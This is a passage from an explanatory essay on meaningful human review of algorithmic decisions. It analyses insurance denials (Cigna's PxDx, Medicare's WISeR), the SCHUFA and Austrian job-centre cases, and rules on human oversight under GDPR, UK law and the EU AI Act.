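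A test with separate reviewers for different local groups is much less informative, because its programs were right only 45% to 55% of the time on new data, about as often as guessing would be. The worry behind the test still makes sense, since a caseworker who sees only one town's job seekers can't tell whether the whole country is meeting a target. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest telling caseworkers what the official wants to achieve and showing them running totals for the whole service.

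These tests had no human participants, so they show how a reviewer could affect an objective, not what reviewers usually do. Whoever sets the objective should not always prevail. For example, the humanities endowment's chairman disagreed with DOGE about which grants to cancel, and he had the legal authority to decide. Before an agency tries to make its reviewers follow an objective, it should establish that whoever set the objective had the right to do so.

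### Evidence and approval before adoption

Green proposes institutional oversight instead, with most of the scrutiny coming before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be off limits however accurate the software became. Better human review can't fix a system whose purpose is unjust, and might even help an agency defend it.

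For everything else, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how far independent, published tests support the algorithm:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm only if research shows that it helps | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, perhaps with light supervision | People decide, with the algorithm only if research shows that it helps |

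Under Green's proposal, an agency that plans to use human reviewers would need evidence that people can catch bad recommendations. Green proposes quick experiments with members of the public to find obvious problems, then experiments with the professionals who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would monitor overrides, including whether they differ by race. The question about humanities grants that Fox put to ChatGPT would have failed at the start, because nobody had tested the question or the people who were to review the answers.

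The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology, and they must publish a report and discuss it at an open meeting. American federal agencies could adapt their procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a draft, take comments and explain how they responded to the comments in the final version.

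The proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, and it would make a moral crumple zone harder to create, because an agency could no longer say that it had trusted its staff to catch errors. But an agency would need evidence to introduce an algorithm and none to keep its present methods, however bad they are. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, people with AI clearly outperformed people alone, so a slow approval process could leave patients or claimants with worse decisions in the meantime. Green points out that rejecting an algorithm doesn't oblige an agency to keep its current process. Still, a fair test would apply the same standard to the existing process and the proposed one.

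Laboratory results might also mislead the people who approve a system. Participants in an experiment don't have a supervisor to fear, a queue of waiting cases or a family's full records, all of which seem to have affected overrides in Poland and Pennsylvania. Green recommends continued monitoring partly for this reason. Someone also has to decide when the agency must seek approval again. Allegheny County has replaced its model several times, and an agency that uses a language model may get a new version from its supplier every few months.

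Public approval doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. Approving a system in advance differs from electing a judge, but both can reward officials for looking tough. The people most affected by a bail or benefits algorithm are often a small, unpopular minority. An elected council could approve a system that treats them badly, so they may also need rights that a majority can't vote away.

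Prior approval also can't help someone whose file contains a mistake. Even a well-tested, council-approved system will get some cases wrong, and the person affected needs someone with the time, information and authority to correct the decision. Green's proposal leaves that role in place but would stop agencies from using it as their reason to adopt the system.

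## Insurance denials and the laws that require a human reviewer

In many American states, a health insurer can deny a claim on medical grounds only after one of its own doctors has reviewed it. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022 through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

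At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would take about 40 hours, roughly a working week, at the average speed.

In Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", staff listed the illnesses that qualified each test or treatment for payment, and software flagged claims that didn't match the list. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Every month the company sent its doctors a scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

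Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody goes without care because of it, since the reviews happen after treatment. Cigna's lawyers call the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). They say doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

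Even by Cigna's account, the doctors see mostly what the software has already compared. They can notice that it has matched two codes wrongly, but they can't learn anything from the patient's history. When Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would have required a test. Eventually, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

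### The list and what it saved

According to former executives, an ordinary medical review can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars. If a review costs c, the bill is b, and the chance that the review will justify a refusal is r, then reviewing the claim saves money only when

r × b > c

If a test costs $350 and a review costs $200, review saves money only when r is above 57%. Below that, it is cheaper to pay every claim without review, as Cigna used to do for many small bills. PxDx reduced the cost of review, c, to almost nothing, so refusing small claims became worthwhile.

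In 2014 Cigna officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. At the time, the company paid for the test regardless of the patient's condition. In a presentation, Cigna estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. The company acknowledged that patients would have a worse experience and might pay more themselves, but it added the test to the list.

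The officials who made that decision set the objective, and a doctor who later overturned a single denial would not have changed the list.

Alan Muney, who led the team that developed PxDx, said the list was meant to prevent unnecessary or harmful care and caught claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. That may be true of most of those claims, and the savings alone don't prove otherwise. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If 20% of the 17,800 nerve-test denials were wrong, about 3,560 patients a year would have a good case, but at the expected rate only about 178 of them would appeal. Appeals would then correct few errors and give the company a poor estimate of how many there were.

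### A doctor who "pushes the button"

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The court held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language.

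The patients also relied on a California law that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The court thought that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision themselves.

At this stage the court had to assume that the patients' account was true, so it has not ruled on what Cigna's doctors did. It removed three of the six patients from these claims because they offered no evidence against a Cigna officer's statement that PxDx had not handled their bills. It also dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits. The remaining claims are about how Cigna made its decisions, and the patients can win without proving that Cigna should have paid.

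According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to apply to represent everyone in their position. The schedule then in force set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

California later tightened its law with the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025 and bars software from denying care on medical grounds. The clinician who decides must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances, information that PxDx left out. The Act doesn't set a minimum review time or restrict speed scorecards.

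In a separate lawsuit, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, families sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long an older patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. They say the company stopped paying when the predicted period ended and disciplined employees who departed from the prediction. UnitedHealth replies that the program only helps staff plan care and that doctors decide on coverage. In February 2025 a judge allowed the families' contract claims to continue. According to CEPR, a think tank, a Senate investigation found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS had refused a disproportionate share of requests for this kind of care. If employees did risk discipline for departing from the prediction, they were in a similar position to the Polish clerks, who expected trouble only for the changes they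 made.

### Medicare pays by the denial

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and people with disabilities. In its traditional form, it rarely required doctors to ask for approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a six-year trial of requiring approval in advance, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The trial covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state a technology company uses AI to assess requests for services such as steroid injections in the spine. A doctor can skip the request, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

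CMS had reasons to try WISeR. In *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026), CBS News reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the services in the trial, rose by nearly 700% in two years. An earlier trial that required approval for regular non-emergency ambulance journeys did not lead to more emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths, according to the Federal Register notice of WISeR (2025).

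CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the companies must apply Medicare's existing national and local coverage criteria, not write their own. Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The company normally has three days to answer. A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician.

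However, CMS pays the companies for refusals. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out the calculation for a request made in advance, which comes to

payment = typical cost of the service × discount × company's share × quality adjustment

The company's share can be as much as 20% of the savings, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The company gets nothing for a refusal that is overturned on resubmission or appeal, and only one payment per patient for each service. The quality adjustment reflects how accurate and prompt its decisions are. After suing for CMS's records, the EFF found that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%.

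Suppose each refused service would have cost $1,000 and the company's share is 20%, ignoring the discount. A careful company that correctly refuses 1,000 requests earns $200,000. A careless one refuses the same 1,000 and another 200 that it should have approved. If doctors get 50 of those reversed and CMS cuts its payments by 10%, it earns 1,150 × $180, or $207,000. If doctors get 100 reversed, it earns $198,000. So under this formula, the careless company earns more unless doctors get nearly half of the wrong refusals reversed.

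The example leaves out some penalties. Each resubmission costs the company money to process, and CMS can withhold its payments, demand a corrective plan or remove it from the trial. Still, the clinician who reviews a refusal works for a company that is paid only if the refusal stands. CMS's rules give that clinician information and authority, but not independence from the company's financial interest.

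### The first results of the trial

In Texas, the company at first approved about 62% of requests, and physician review raised the figure to 84%, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Review thus reversed about 58% of the initial refusals, so some doctors clearly did more than sign off on the first decisions. But such a high rate suggests that those decisions were poor or that the requests arrived without the right documents, and in either case patients had to wait. The figures cover a short period in one state.

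The records the EFF obtained contain worse results elsewhere. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved, and CMS required it to submit a corrective plan. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. Before the launch, the company for Ohio told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. While it lasted, this would have spared patients from wrong refusals, but it would also have meant no real test of the model in Ohio.

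Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett provided the best early evidence on WISeR's effect by comparing the six states in the trial with the rest of the country. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other services in the trial fell by 19.5% (HealthDay, *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program*, 2026). Services outside the trial did not change significantly (TechTarget, *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*), so the approval requirement probably caused the fall.

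Neprash said they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. CMS needs to know this before it calls the trial a success, because the payment formula would reward the companies for reducing either kind. Blind second reviews of a random sample of files would help answer this. In June 2026, Representative DelBene's office (2026) was still asking CMS for much simpler figures, such as how many requests the companies had approved, refused and dismissed in each state, and how many refusals had led to an appeal.

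The clinicians who review individual refusals cannot change the trial's payment formula, but Congress and CMS can. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that WISeR is legally a rule, and agencies must submit rules to Congress before they take effect. The Medicare Policy Initiative reports that Democrats then introduced resolutions to repeal the model.

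### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law starts from a decision's effect on the person, rather than from the reviewer's profession as California's law does. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

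Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a decision still counts as solely automated if a person simply approves everything the system produces. For human review to count, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and do more than make a token gesture. By that standard, PxDx as ProPublica described it would be solely automated despite the doctors' signatures.

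In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a second loophole. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells this score to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that Article 22 didn't apply because it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

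The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the bank's step counted, neither organisation would have been responsible under Article 22, since SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank could say its loan officer had made the decision. The woman would also have had trouble getting an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

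The judgment shifts attention from who signs a decision to what determines it. It doesn't give a percentage for "strongly". As with override rates, the share of scores that a bank follows can't show on its own whether its decisions depend strongly on them.

Article 22 barely addresses the objective. SCHUFA may still choose what its model predicts, and the bank may still choose the cut-off. Under the exception for decisions authorised by law, the legislature must provide safeguards, but it could authorise a system without discussing its weights.

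### The Austrian job-centre model in court

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a model that estimated each job seeker's chance of finding work. People with at least a 66% chance of working 90 days within the next seven months went into the top group. Those with less than a 25% chance of working 180 days within two years went into the bottom group. The service meant to concentrate expensive training on everyone in between because it expected the money to help them most. This choice was close to the greatest-gain rule.

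One published version of the short-term model subtracted 0.14 from the score for women, a further 0.15 for women with care duties, and 0.70 for anyone aged 50 or over. Subtracting 0.70 roughly halves a person's odds of finding work, so someone with an even chance would fall to about one in three if only their age group changed. The developers estimated these numbers from past employment, so the numbers partly reflect how employers had treated women and older people. The service itself decided to use them to ration training.

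Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, before its national launch. It doubted that busy counsellors would do much more than adopt the computer's result. That December the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban on the grounds that counsellors had the final say. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling and sent the case back. Even though counsellors had the final say, the calculation could itself be an automated decision if the calculated chance decisively determined how the service treated a person.

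The test is better than asking whether a counsellor was present, but it is harder to apply. A court would need to know how long counsellors had for each person, what they could see beyond the score, and how often and why they changed a person's group. Written instructions to use their own judgement are weak evidence that counsellors did so, since clerks in Poland could also change a profile and almost never did.

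Stronger review would not have resolved the main objection to the Austrian model either. Even if counsellors had corrected every misclassification, people with a low chance of finding work would still have received less training, because that was the policy. Someone who thinks the worst off should get priority would have to challenge the service's management or the ministry.

### Britain's meaningful involvement

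After leaving the EU, Britain kept its own version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22 of that version to define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

The Act also made it easier to automate decisions. Organisations may now make most automated decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions, if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information, including health records, so a hospital would have less freedom than a lender.

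The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, had already set fairly demanding criteria in its guidance on AI and data protection. Reviewers must weigh and interpret the system's recommendation and consider all the available input data as well as other factors. They need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they really assessed its outputs, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated.

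That last part puts the burden of proof on the organisation. An organisation with a good system could defend a low override rate with records of what its reviewers had checked. But reviewers might start to write a standard sentence in every file to prove that they had looked. A repeat review by a second person would be harder to fake.

Ministers can also make regulations specifying whether a particular kind of human involvement counts as meaningful. They could use this power to rule out batch approval, or to accept a convenient but superficial check. Like Article 22, the British test applies to decisions about a person and doesn't cover the choice of objective.

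### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of AI software and the conditions in which people use it. It puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits or healthcare, those that assess creditworthiness, and those that set health insurance prices.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stop it, and disregard or reverse a particular output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, the deployer, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support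 them.

Awareness is a modest aim, since professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment relied on biased software even though the researchers had told them it might lead them to discriminate. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act puts too much of this duty on the provider, when the causes of automation bias often lie in the workplace. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give caseworkers more time or stop managers from judging them by how many files they close.

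The Act may also fail to cover simpler systems, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A list such as PxDx, or a published formula such as the American lung score, could fall outside the Act, although such a system can determine outcomes as much as a learned model can. The high-risk category for health insurance covers pricing and risk assessment, but not the payment of claims.

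These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for systems such as benefits software, but a law in force since July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, people in the EU who want to challenge a superficial review must rely mainly on data protection law and national law.

The rules differ in what they require of a reviewer:

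| | Time | Information | Authority | Freedom from targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No minimum | Patient's own history and circumstances | A licensed clinician must decide | Not in the 2025 Act |
| WISeR | No minimum for the clinician | The doctor's request and clinical documents | A clinician must review each refusal | Company is paid for refusals |
| GDPR, Article 22, with guidance | No minimum | All relevant data | Power to change the decision | Not mentioned |
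| British test, with guidance | No minimum | All input data and other factors | Power to go against the recommendation | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | "Necessary support" | The system's abilities and limits | Power to disregard or reverse | Not mentioned |

Targets are easier to regulate than review time, for which a fixed minimum would be crude because some files need one minute and others an hour. A law could forbid an organisation to pay or rank reviewers by the number of recommendations they accept, or to make its own income depend on refusals. Cigna's scorecards and Medicare's payment formula are written down, so an inspector could assess them much more easily than a reviewer's state of mind.

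### Duties on whoever chooses the objective

Other provisions apply more directly to the person who sets the objective. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation in the EU to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts an automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions. The organisation must describe the purpose, explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, and assess the risks to the people affected. Where appropriate, it must also ask those people or their representatives for their views. An Austrian job seeker could have used such a consultation to object to the policy on training, which no counsellor could have changed in an interview.

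The AI Act also requires public bodies and some private companies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. They must state who is likely to be affected, what harm those people may suffer, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. The Act also requires technical documentation, which under Annex IV must include what the developers designed the system "to optimise for". This is the clearest reference to an objective function in any of these laws. But the documentation is for regulators, and a patient or claimant has no general right to read it.

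French law gives the individual more information. Anyone who receives an administrative decision based on an algorithm can ask for the criteria and, where relevant, the weights applied to their case. Public bodies above a certain size must also publish the main rules of such algorithms online. Under a law like this, someone in patient A's position could learn that urgency counted for half the score and argue that it should count for more.

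In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation under the GDPR in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet, another credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court said it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, but a bare mathematical formula would not be an adequate explanation. The ruling helps people find errors in their own case, but it doesn't oblige the company to defend its choice of what to predict.

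California also requires health insurers to involve practising clinicians in developing their criteria for approving or refusing care, and to disclose them to the public on request. A patient might learn from the published criteria which illnesses justify a nerve test, but not that officials had chosen this test for automatic denial after estimating how much money they would save.

All of these duties can become formalities, as review can. The organisation that wants the system usually writes the assessment, and it may have already bought the software. Publication doesn't oblige anyone to reply to criticism. In the American lung dispute, patient groups could argue over five percentage points because the network had published its weights, but the board adopted the change before asking for their comments.

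Cigna's presentation on the nerve test contained much of what an impact assessment would require, including estimates of the number of extra denials, the savings and the cost to patients. The people who read it worked for Cigna, which would keep the savings, and they approved the change. A similar document would have protected patients better if it had gone beforehand to a regulator with the power to reject the change.
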